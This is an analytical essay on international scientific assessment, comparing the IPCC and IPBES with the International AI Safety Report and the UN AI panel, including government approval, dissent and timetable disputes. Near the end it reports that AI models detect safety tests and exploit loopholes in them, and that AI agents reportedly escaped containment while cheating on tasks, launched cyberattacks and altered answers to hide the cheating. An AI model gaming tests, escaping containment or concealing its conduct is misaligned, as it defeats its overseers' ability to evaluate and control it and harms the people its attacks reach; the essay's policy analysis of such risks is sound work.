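# International scientific assessment of AI risk: why governments accept it and whether it changes what they do

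## What a shared scientific assessment is and what it costs a state

A scientific assessment is a structured review in which experts tell decision-makers what the existing research on a problem shows. The experts do no new research and set no rules. Governments that share an assessment receive the same account of the problem, and each remains free to act on it or not. The practice is common in environmental policy. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, report two or three international assessments a year on climate change, ozone depletion and acid rain alone between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. Governments adopted the practice for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023.

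Two bodies now do this work for AI. The International AI Safety Report (AI Safety Report) is a series chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the backing of 28 countries and the European Union. It reviews research on what the most capable general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they carry, and how well anyone can test for or reduce those risks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel) dates from 2025 and has 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. It presents its report to the Global Dialogue, a yearly UN meeting on AI governance.

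Both have older models in two bodies that assess environmental science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, assesses climate research for 195 member governments. Those governments commission and review each assessment and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) assesses the state of nature and what people gain from it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that IPBES was modelled partly on the IPCC and that its members also approve the summaries, though usually in less detail.

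### Assessment, research and rules

Clark and colleagues define an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and publish it in a form meant to help with decisions. "Formal" means that an outsider can tell who took part, what they produced and who issued it. The requirement to publish excludes private advice to a minister from the ministry's own scientists. Their definition is slightly wider than the one above because it also covers exercises that include new research, which the IPCC leaves to others.

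People often confuse assessment with activities that require much more of a state. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews many of these activities, and most of the following examples come from that paper.

Research produces new findings. For example, the UK's AI Safety Institute worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI on a sketch of how a developer might argue that a model poses no serious hacking risk. Standard-setting produces specifications for others to follow. A joint subcommittee of two international standards bodies, the ISO and the IEC, does this for AI. Monitoring means collecting information on what particular actors are doing. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.

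Inspectors examine AI models or facilities directly. The British and American AI safety institutes came close to this when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. International inspectors might enter large data centres, a possibility that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Enforcement attaches consequences to what an inspector or monitor finds. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, a network of safety institutes could order a developer to pause work on a model with unacceptable risks.

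An assessment can inform any of these activities. For example, a standards committee may draw on it, or negotiators may base a treaty on it. But the experts who wrote it gain no authority, which here means the power to bind, inspect or sanction a state. The two AI bodies, the IPCC and IPBES all lack such authority.

### What a state gives up

A sovereignty cost is what a state gives up when it hands a task to an international body. The state can lose some of its freedom to decide, its control over information, or its standing (how others regard it and how much influence it has).

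Scholars define sovereignty costs more or less broadly. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik defined them as the surrender of national discretion. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, use the term for anything from a different outcome on one issue to the loss of decision-making over a whole field, or deeper encroachments on the state. The lawyer Curtis Bradley and the political scientist Judith Kelley cite both definitions in *The Concept of International Delegation* (2008), but think the term can mislead because a state that signs an agreement is exercising its sovereignty, and cooperation may give it more control over what crosses its borders. This is a fair objection to treating every sovereignty cost as a net loss, but the costs still exist.

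An assessment does little to limit a state's freedom to decide. A government can read it, disagree and carry on as before, and no court or council will penalise it. The IPCC adds a further protection by requiring its assessments to be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, which means they may describe options and their consequences but may not recommend one. A non-binding assessment could still constrain states later if a binding agreement gave it weight. Bradley and Kelley give an example from food safety. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body, issues food standards that are not binding in themselves. A World Trade Organization agreement then made them presumptive rules, so a state that wants stricter ones has to produce scientific evidence of a risk. The European Union lost a dispute over hormone-treated beef on this point. Codex sets standards and does not assess research, but a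 treaty could give weight to an assessment in the same way.

Inspection and assessment differ most in how much control over information a state gives up. Ho and colleagues expect some states to fear that international inspectors would expose their secrets to adversaries, and they note that agreement gets harder as monitoring gets more intrusive. The interim edition of the AI Safety Report, published in May 2024, relied only on published sources and had no way to take in classified or proprietary data, according to Pouget and colleagues, so governments disclosed nothing by taking part. This limits the assessment, because companies keep much of the newest information about AI to themselves. States and firms would have to give up more if an assessment tried to obtain that information.

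An advisory body can still affect a state's standing because, as Bradley and Kelley observe, it gets a platform from which to influence debate. They mention a working group on internet governance that the UN Secretary-General set up, which was due to report in 2005. The group had no power to decide anything, but it recommended that a new Global Internet Council take over the United States' oversight of ICANN, the organisation that manages internet names and addresses. Just before publication, Washington announced that it meant to keep the role, and the exercise led to a discussion forum instead. The United States lost no freedom to decide and gave away no secrets, but it had to defend in public an arrangement that it would rather have left alone.

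Weaker states have their own reason to worry about a shared assessment. Clark and colleagues summarise a sceptical school of international relations, in which governments assume that others release information to gain an advantage, and a global assessment is another way for powerful countries to steer weak ones. Pouget and colleagues warn that an assessment confined to the risks of advanced AI may look like a decision about the world's priorities, and may frustrate countries that mainly fear missing out on the technology.

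The same body can also burden one state much more than another. In Bradley and Kelley's example, the Dominican Republic and Iran could accept identical limits from the IAEA, but only Iran would be giving up something it might want. They add that delegating is most burdensome where national security is at stake. This suggests that a critical finding about the most advanced AI systems would burden the few countries that build them and hardly any others. The United States, home to several of the leading developers, is among the few states that have objected to the UN Panel.

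### Two published lists of functions

If assessment costs states little, it should rank near the bottom of any list of international functions ordered by cost. Two well-known lists appear at first to provide such a ranking.

One comes from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts whom the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (December 2023), set out seven functions for international governance, arranged them by "institutional hardness", and estimated how long the tasks under each would take to set up. The table shows the functions in that order with the time estimates.

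| Place (softest first) | Function | Expected time to set up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horizon scanning and scientific consensus | 6–12 months |
| 2 | Making national rules compatible with one another and with international norms | 6–24 months |
| 3 | Standards, safety and risk-management frameworks | 12–24 months |
| 4 | Help with developing and using AI, including liability rules and cross-border testing | 12–24 months |
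| 5 | Shared data, computing power and talent | 12–24 months |
| 6 | Monitoring, incident reporting and emergency response | Over 36 months |
| 7 | Norms, compliance and accountability | 24 to over 36 months |

This ordering runs from assessment at the soft end to compliance at the hard end. But the group did not define hardness, and it cannot have meant loss of sovereignty. It ranked sharing computing power and talent as harder than setting safety standards, although a state that receives computing power gives up less than one that has to rewrite its rules. The set-up times give some indication of how difficult states would find it to agree, but they are estimates of effort, and no one derived them from what a state would lose.

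The items at the soft end of the list also go beyond an IPCC-style review. Under "scientific assessment", the UN AI Advisory Body called for a public review of international, regional and national AI policies at least every six months. Under "risk classification", it called for grading existing and upcoming models on a scale that runs up to "untenable". A public review of a government's policies affects its standing, and grading an unreleased model requires information that its developer has not published. So a state gives up little by accepting an assessment that keeps to published research, but not everything called an assessment does. UNSCEB (2024), a white paper from the board that coordinates the UN's agencies, also puts scientific consensus first among the functions of AI governance.

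Bradley and Kelley sort "international delegation", in which at least two states empower an international body to decide or do something, into eight types. They use "authority" in a looser sense than the one given above, so a body that can only advise still counts. The types are legislative, adjudicative, regulatory, monitoring and enforcement, agenda-setting, research and advice, policy implementation, and redelegation, which is the power to pass a task on to someone else. Research and advice is by definition not binding, and the IPCC is one of their examples of it.

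Bradley and Kelley do not rank the eight types when they list them, but in a separate discussion they partly rank them by how much a state gives up. They think a state is likely to lose the most decision-making power to a body that can make binding law without each state's ratification, or to a court whose judgments take direct effect at home. Monitoring can also reduce autonomy, especially when it brings outsiders onto a state's territory, and regulatory power shifts decisions to a lesser degree. For research and advice, they name only the indirect influence that comes with a platform and the expense, which can be considerable for large research facilities. They expect all these burdens to grow with a body's independence and the legal effect of what it produces. Independence may therefore lead readers to trust an assessment's experts more, but it also makes the experts harder for governments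 to control.

Neither text ranks international functions by how much sovereignty states give up. The claim that states give up little by accepting an assessment is based on what an assessment requires of them. It holds well for their freedom to decide and their information, but much less well for their standing.

### The call for an "IPCC for AI"

Ho and colleagues, who first proposed such a body for AI in July 2023, wanted a Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the IPCC, IPBES and the panel that assesses the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol. They emphasised the need for a shared assessment more than its low cost. Experts disagreed about what advanced AI might do, they argued, and some dangers might call for joint action before they appeared, which is hard to organise without an agreed picture of where the technology is heading. Bengio, who took charge of the AI Safety Report some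 months later, was a co-author. That December, the UN AI Advisory Body also proposed an independent, expert-led process, "similar to the IPCC", that would report about every six months. The UN's member states took up the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which committed them to a scientific panel on AI.

Ho and colleagues had doubts about their own proposal. The latest IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and research on the risks of advanced AI offered nothing comparable. They also feared that politics would influence the work, and concluded that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build a consensus and that smaller, less official panels might keep up better with the technology. In their chart of functions and goals, building consensus helps to spread beneficial technology and make development safe, but does not help to harmonise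 regulation or manage geopolitical risk.

Pouget and colleagues go further, calling shared scientific understanding a necessary precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though they grant that it does not guarantee cooperation. In *The future of Global Environmental Assessments*, Bennett, Reid and colleagues credit such assessments with influencing environmental policy. Clark and colleagues began their study with a demanding standard for testing such claims: an assessment has influence if it leads governments to adopt policies and behaviour that they would not have adopted otherwise.

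Why do most states accept a shared assessment of AI, when it may affect their standing and they could leave the work to their own scientists? And once they accept it, does it change what they do?

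## How governments and scientists share control in the IPCC and IPBES

The IPCC's member governments decide whether to commission a report and what it should cover. Scientists then spend several years writing it and control most of that stage, before the governments meet again to approve the summary for policymakers. IPBES divides the work in a similar way, but it takes requests from more people and draws on more kinds of knowledge.

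Three working groups carry out the IPCC's main assessments. One covers the physical science of climate change, another its impacts and how people can adapt to them, and the third mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. Each group produces a volume with its own summary, and a shorter synthesis report follows. The governments, who together form "the Panel", elect a Bureau of climate experts to guide the work between their meetings. The Bureau had 31 members in 2014, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's record of one of those meetings, *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014).

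### From outline to accepted report

A report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate the participants, and the Bureau of the relevant working group chooses among them. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), the Panel then decides whether to go ahead, and agrees the scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments therefore have the final say at this stage, and some oil-producing states have used it to oppose references to "fossil fuel". But the outline only lists topics, so authors have a good deal of freedom in how they treat each one.

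Governments and observer organisations also nominate authors, and the working group's Bureau chooses among them. The Bureau can also choose experts who were not nominated but whose published work it knows. It has to balance scientific views, regions, gender and previous experience of the IPCC, and each team should normally include at least two authors from developing countries. The Bureau must then explain its choices to the Panel.

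The authors base their first draft mainly on peer-reviewed research. They may use other material if they can justify it and reviewers can see it. Where scientists disagree, the authors must set out each view that has significant support. Outside experts review this draft, normally for eight weeks, while governments receive it only for information. Experts and governments then review a second draft at the same time, for at least eight weeks, and each government sends back a single set of comments. The authors must take these comments into account, and independent review editors work with them on each chapter, but no government can dictate a change. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

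Authors must also state how sure they are, using a fixed vocabulary. Edenhofer, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2014), in *Summary for Policymakers*, the summary of the mitigation volume in the IPCC's fifth assessment, define two scales. *Confidence* is a judgement about how well founded a finding is. The authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and from these they arrive at one of five levels, from very low to very high. *Likelihood* is the probability of an outcome, and authors give it only where they can put numbers on it. The main terms are these:

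| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

That summary gives high confidence to the finding that global emissions kept rising between 1970 and 2010, for example, but only medium confidence to its findings on how much each economic sector contributed to the rise after 2000. The fixed terms also make it easier to notice when someone weakens a finding, because a change from "very likely" to "likely" has a definite meaning, while a change from "serious" to "significant" can pass as a matter of style.

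The working group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting the summary for policymakers. Governments comment on it in writing, first alongside the second draft of the full report and again shortly before the approval session. Their delegates then meet for several days to go through it line by line. Under the IPCC's principles, they must make every effort to reach consensus, and if they fail, a government can have its differing view recorded. In practice, delegates often reword or delete a sentence that one of them will not accept. The chapters' lead authors also attend, and delegates should consult them to ensure the summary agrees with the full report. Governments can therefore decide how to word a finding in the summary, or whether to include it, but they should not be able to insert a claim that the chapters contradict.

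Governments only "accept" the full report, which means that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed it line by line. Its cover must carry a statement that they did not approve it in detail, and the lead authors remain responsible for the chapters. Negotiation over the summary can still affect the chapters, because the authors may revise a chapter that no longer matches the approved summary, though they must list the changes for the Panel. For the synthesis report, governments approve the summary line by line and go through the longer text section by section.

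Some of these rules come from an outside review in 2010. Critics had found errors in the fourth assessment; the best known was a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the panel worked. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, in August the council recommended changes to the IPCC's management, clearer criteria for selecting participants and sources, and more consistent treatment of uncertainty across the three working groups. Over the next two years governments adopted rules on using sources not published in journals, a process for correcting errors and a conflict-of-interest policy, and set up an executive committee, but they kept line-by-line approval.

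### The 2014 summary on mitigation

Delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014 to approve the summary of the mitigation volume of the IPCC's fifth assessment. Experts and governments had sent in more than 38,000 comments. The hardest dispute was over the draft's division of countries into four income groups, with emissions shown for each. A leaked version traced the rise in emissions mainly to growing populations and economies in the developing world, above all in China and other large countries.

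Governments were then negotiating the climate agreement that they would conclude in Paris the following year, and a chart showing whose emissions were growing could easily start an argument about who should cut them. The Third Pole, a news site that covers the environment in Asia, reported that developing countries objected that the graphs would help industrialised countries, which they hold responsible for most past emissions, to reopen the question of how to share the burden. Before Berlin, one of the written comments that the IPCC published on the draft had warned that grouping countries by income "can be misleading for policymakers", and asked for figures that took account of population and of each region's past emissions.

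This was partly a scientific objection. A group's total depends on which countries are in it and how many people live there, and a chart of growth since 2000 gives a very different impression from one of total emissions since 1750. The authors could have answered the objection by adding per-person figures and historical totals, but governments removed the income groups instead.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, compared the approved summary with the leaked draft and found that the income groups were among the most conspicuous cuts. The section on trends that Edenhofer and colleagues published breaks emissions down by gas, economic sector and cause. It reports that emissions reached the equivalent of 49 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2010, that energy supply accounted for 47% of the increase since 2000, and that economic growth had become a much stronger driver.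 It does not show which group of countries the increase in emissions came from. The summary also says that countries' past and future contributions to greenhouse gases in the atmosphere "are different", but gives no figure.

The deleted information remained in the 16 chapters of the full report, which is public. Far fewer people read those chapters than the summary, which the Center for American Progress called the most visible part of the report.

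Countries outside the developing world also asked for cuts. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained afterwards that delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject because they would approve only what made no government uncomfortable. In the published summary, the section on international cooperation begins on the last of 33 pages.

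Other changes added text or moved it. Venezuela, supported by China, Bolivia and others, complained that the draft no longer mentioned the objective of the UN's climate convention, and the approved summary quotes that objective in full. The United States worried that people would interpret the term "global commons" in different ways. The approved text describes climate change as a collective action problem and mentions "global commons" only in a footnote, which adds that the term has no specific implications for legal arrangements or for how countries share the effort. Saudi Arabia, supported by China, wanted the introduction to state that the report did not recommend particular goals. Switzerland thought this unnecessary because IPCC reports are never prescriptive, but the delegates agreed on a similar sentence. None of these edits removed any science, but they show how carefully delegates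 look for words that another government could use against them in a negotiation.

Twelve developing countries, including India, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Bolivia, still recorded reservations about the full report and its technical summary, according to Raman's *Developing countries express reservations over UN climate change report*.

### How IPBES differs

IPBES dates from 2012 and has about 150 member governments. The IPCC had 195 in 2024, before the United States withdrew. The IPCC reviews all of climate science in each cycle, while IPBES mostly takes one topic at a time, such as pollinators, land degradation or invasive species. Governments and the international biodiversity conventions submit requests, and UN bodies, scientific organisations and Indigenous groups can make suggestions. The member governments then choose which of these to include in a multi-year work programme.

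For each assessment, IPBES assembles a group of experts that disbands when the work is finished. A standing panel of 25 scientists, five from each UN region, selects the experts, mostly from government nominees. The experts draft, review and revise much as IPCC authors do. Governments then approve the summary and accept the chapters.

IPBES differs most from the IPCC in what it counts as evidence. Much of what farmers, herders, fishers and Indigenous communities know about local plants, animals and soils has never appeared in a journal. In 2017 IPBES adopted a formal approach to including this knowledge. Its authors hold workshops with these communities while planning and drafting an assessment, and invite them to comment on the text. The authors also use government reports and other literature not published in journals. The 2019 global assessment, which 145 experts wrote over three years,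 drew on about 15,000 scientific and government sources as well as Indigenous and local knowledge. Such evidence is harder for an outsider to check than a journal article, so much depends on whether the authors record who told them what, and whether those people agree with how the assessment presents it.

IPBES usually finishes an assessment in two to four years. The IPCC typically takes six to seven, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC meeting in Sofia fails to agree timeline for seventh assessment report*. A full IPCC assessment takes longer partly because it consists of three large volumes and a synthesis.

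Both organisations are cheap for their size. IPBES spends roughly 10 million US dollars a year. The IPCC's budget for 2027 is about 10 million Swiss francs (11.7 million dollars), according to *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*, a news agency report in the Costa Rican newspaper La Nación. These sums leave out the largest contribution, the authors' time. The IPCC does not pay its authors, and more than 800 authors and review editors from 85 countries worked on its fifth assessment.

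### What approval gains and what it costs

Approving a summary is supposed to commit governments to its findings. Without approval, each government could choose which experts to believe. A minister whose delegation agreed to every sentence cannot easily dismiss the summary as the opinion of foreign scientists, and negotiators can cite it as common ground.

Events in 2018 showed how limited that commitment can be. In October, governments approved, line by line, the summary of an IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a decision to "welcome" the report and offered only to "note" it. Approval still made it harder for them to dispute the findings, and they objected to endorsing the report rather than to particular sentences in it.

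IPCC assessments would still be slow without government approval. An approval session lasts about a week, and the three or four sessions in a cycle add up to about a month. Government reviews and preparation for the sessions take longer, but most of the six or seven years goes into writing and revising the three volumes.

The more serious criticism is that government approval weakens the text. The climate scientist Katharine Mach and three colleagues tested this in 2016 by comparing drafts of recent IPCC summaries with the versions governments approved. The summaries usually got longer, by 17% to 53%. The researchers followed one summary through every stage. Its authors made most of the changes before the approval session, in response to written comments, and these changes mainly made the text clearer and more rigorous. During the session, delegates mostly added examples and points relevant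 to policy. Summaries shrank only where an issue was politically very sensitive and delegates could not agree.

These results are evidence against the idea that governments routinely strip the summaries of substance. But a longer summary is not necessarily a stronger one, because qualifications also add words. The exceptions matter too. If delegates delete text mainly where governments' interests clash most, the summary loses information on the questions negotiators are trying to settle, as it did in Berlin.

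Several authors who were in Berlin defended the result. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, said the authors' involvement had kept the summary consistent with the science and that it "remains scientifically credible", according to Carbon Brief, a climate news site. David Victor, another author, thought narrower reports would not solve the problem because the IPCC's conclusions could not be separated from policy. Navroz Dubash and two other lead authors wanted the IPCC to embrace the political implications of its science, and ruled out removing government approval.

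Edenhofer's defence is persuasive about what the summary contains, because authors in the room can block a sentence that contradicts their chapters. But they have no comparable way to stop delegates from deleting a sentence, since a summary can leave out something important and still be accurate.

### The timetable of the seventh assessment

Governments can also affect an assessment by deciding when it appears. According to IISD, the institute that publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they agreed on the timetable with little difficulty in both the fifth and sixth cycles. In the sixth, they settled it less than two years after the cycle began. But the seventh cycle began in July 2023, and at a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed to agree on its timetable for the sixth time running, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting.

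They disagree about whether all three volumes should be ready for the second "global stocktake". This is the review that the Paris Agreement requires every five years of how far countries have got, collectively, towards its goals. The first ended in 2023 and drew on the sixth assessment. The second ends at the UN climate conference in late 2028. In Addis Ababa delegates narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out as follows:

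| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes in 2028, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). They argue that the stocktake should use the latest science. An envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief that a handful of countries were delaying "the science we need back home to help us save lives and livelihoods".

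Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya have resisted that schedule. India argued that scientists from developing countries need time to take part properly, and that the IPCC does not exist to serve one review. Saudi Arabia said small government teams could not handle the overlapping reviews and approval sessions. Russia considered option 3 ideal and thought waiting would do little harm.

Some facts support these governments. The Bureau chose the authors only in August 2025, and the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. None of the four timetables would deliver the volumes on impacts or mitigation by then, a point India made when governments were discussing earlier options. But Options 1 and 4 would still get them to ministers before the stocktake concludes. The argument about capacity is weaker than it looks, because the poorest countries and the small islands have some of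 the smallest government teams and want the earlier dates. Saudi Arabia and Russia may be influenced by their large oil exports, which give them reason to prefer a stocktake without a new volume on cutting emissions, but that would not explain Kenya's or India's position.

No one designed the IPCC's assessment cycles and the five-year stocktakes to fit together. The IPCC noticed the mismatch in 2017, and a task group considered three solutions: shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with updates halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake. The group could not agree on any of them.

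In Addis Ababa the dispute spread to the budget. Governments left without agreeing one, which meant the IPCC might have no budget after December. When they met again online in the first week of December, those who opposed publication in 2028 proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work. A French diplomatic source told La Nación's news agency that these governments dropped the proposal when faced with a coalition from five continents, which China had moved to support. Early on 4 December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 and postponed the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC's press release welcomed the outcome. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the release "optimistic", even "misleading", and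 said that the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, warned in April that all three volumes could be published by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted 2029 have already got most of what they asked for without changing the reports' scientific content.

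## How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments have much less control over the AI Safety Report than over an IPCC assessment. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, decides what it covers, who writes it and how the final text reads. Governments nominate advisers to comment on drafts but do not approve any of the text, including a summary.

### From Bletchley to the second edition

The first mandate after Bletchley was for a single report on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. One version was due in the second quarter of 2024 and another in the fourth. The second version came about a month late, and the project has since become a series.

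| Date | Publication | Summit where governments received it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Seoul, May 2024 |
| 29 January 2025 | First full report | Paris, February 2025 |
| 15 October 2025 | First key update | – |
| November 2025 | Second key update | – |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full report | Delhi, February 2026 |

Bengio and 74 other experts had six months to produce the interim report. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explained that he had kept company representatives out of it to avoid conflicts of interest, but he invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next version. Both groups have reviewed drafts ever since. In the second full report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) thank 18 reviewers from industry, including people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and about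 30 from civil society. The key updates are shorter than the full reports, and the first covered new capabilities and what they implied for risk.

The series has no permanent host. When the first full report came out, the UK agreed with the participating countries to run the secretariat until they chose one, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A year later the secretariat had not moved. Nine of its 14 members worked at the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio is based. The British state also owns the copyright and bears much of the cost because it employs most of the secretariat.

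That agreement set no date for a third edition and named Bengio as chair only for 2025, though he also led the 2026 report. Each full report has come out just before one of the international AI summits that began at Bletchley. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a briefing Bengio co-wrote, notes that the summits have hosts through 2028 but still depend on informal arrangements and an ad hoc secretariat. A third edition would therefore have an audience, but would depend on the UK's willingness to keep staffing it.

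### Who has the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lists the principles and procedures for the first report. They give the chair, Bengio, the final decision on the scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version". He also chairs an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit may nominate one panel member, as may a few international organisations. Bengio and the secretariat must seek consensus among the members, but he decides if they can't reach it. Members who still disagree can ask him to print their views in a footnote or an appendix.

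The UK government described these principles as inspired by those of bodies such as the IPCC. Like the IPCC's, they require authors to set out disagreements fairly and stay neutral on policy. But they leave out government approval, the IPCC's most distinctive feature.

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers. Specialists first reviewed early drafts of the parts in their field. The team then sent a combined draft to the panel, a group of senior advisers, and the reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers had to consider all these comments but had to act on them only "where appropriate".

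Many panel members are government officials, so they can tell Bengio what their governments are likely to object to. In the UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*, France's nominee is its national coordinator for AI and the UK's is a ministry's chief scientific adviser. But China nominated a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer. Members also agree to promote the findings in their own countries. The panel for the 2026 edition had nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy countries) and the UN. The United States, which had a nominee in 2025, did not back that edition.

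Panel members can influence the text by persuading its authors. Bengio credited the panel with helping to shape the scope of the interim report and then commenting on the full draft. Panel members cannot, however, remove figures, as the IPCC's delegates did in Berlin. A government's nominee can argue against a chart the government dislikes, but Bengio can still publish it.

The drawback of this independence is that no government has committed itself to the findings. Each full edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Some governments have endorsed the project, but their ministers can still reject any particular finding. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and India's, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his to call for fair access to computing power and data. The Australian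 government's *International AI safety report 2026* web page names the country's panel member and its civil society and industry contributors.

Governments and industry commented on drafts of the first full report but could not insist on changes, so the UK government's statement that neither had any influence over it is too strong. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the comments mattered. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, whereas the 2024 rules for the AI Safety Report require only that the process be public and that contributors' names and interests be disclosed.

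Such broad discretion makes the report's reputation depend heavily on its chair, and Bengio is also a campaigner. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he called uncontrolled frontier AI an unprecedented threat and urged governments to act. A government that disagrees with him on policy could use his advocacy to dismiss the report. The choice of contributors offers some protection, since the senior advisers in 2026 included both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of such predictions.

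### The Irish dissent

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, was the only panel member to put a disagreement on record in the interim report. He worked at Science Foundation Ireland, a public research funder. Bengio printed Seoighe's two comments after the report's conclusion.

Seoighe first objected that the tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as undetermined, but he thought its language might suggest that humanity's prospects were bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of it. Second, he asked for later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and the regulations that might reduce the harm. He also wanted them to discuss assessing how an AI system might affect human rights before anyone builds or deploys it, and called the absence of such assessments from the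 text a significant omission.

At an IPCC approval session, a delegate with the first complaint could have delayed approval of the summary, sentence by sentence, until the wording changed. Seoighe instead got less than a page at the back of the report to dissent. IPCC governments can also record reservations, but only after they have had a chance to change the summary. Seoighe's published dissent was still of some use, since Pouget and colleagues cited it when they criticised the interim report for covering only risks.

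Ireland stayed on the panel, but later editions met its second request only in part. The 2026 edition has chapters on AI-generated manipulation and on human autonomy, and a new section on how societies can become more resilient. But Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered, and left broader concerns such as human rights to other assessments, including the UN Panel's.

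### What the 2026 edition covers and found

The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task, and excludes systems built for one purpose, such as facial recognition. Since 2026 it has concentrated on "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable models. These fall into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control over an AI system) and systemic risks such as damage to the labour market. The report also reviews ways of managing the risks but makes no specific policy recommendations.

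Readers do not always notice the last restriction. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* said that the report recommends combining several layers of protection, and it highlighted three practices: working out in advance how someone might misuse a model, testing for dangerous capabilities, and reporting incidents. When authors write that the evidence favours one method of managing risk over another, they come close to recommending that method, but they stay within their rules by not telling any government to require it.

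Governments can act on several of the report's findings. One is that safety tests before release have become less reliable. Models more often detect that they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. A government that relies on such tests could also require developers to monitor their models after release.

Another finding is that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. The companies did this voluntarily, but a government could require the same tests and safeguards of every developer.

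Bengio and colleagues also found that 12 companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025, but that most risk management was still voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to write it into law. Within months, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. It then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, to allow time for assessments. Both requests went well beyond leaving companies to follow their own plans, though neither made risk management a general legal duty.

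The findings on cyberattacks went out of date faster. In February, the International AI Safety Report described growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools to help with attacks. In September, Bengio told the Security Council about attacks that no human had ordered. AI agents from leading companies had escaped their containment while trying to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. An annual report is very quick by the IPCC's standards, but a government that relied on this one alone would have been seven months behind on a serious development.

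### A proposal for two reports

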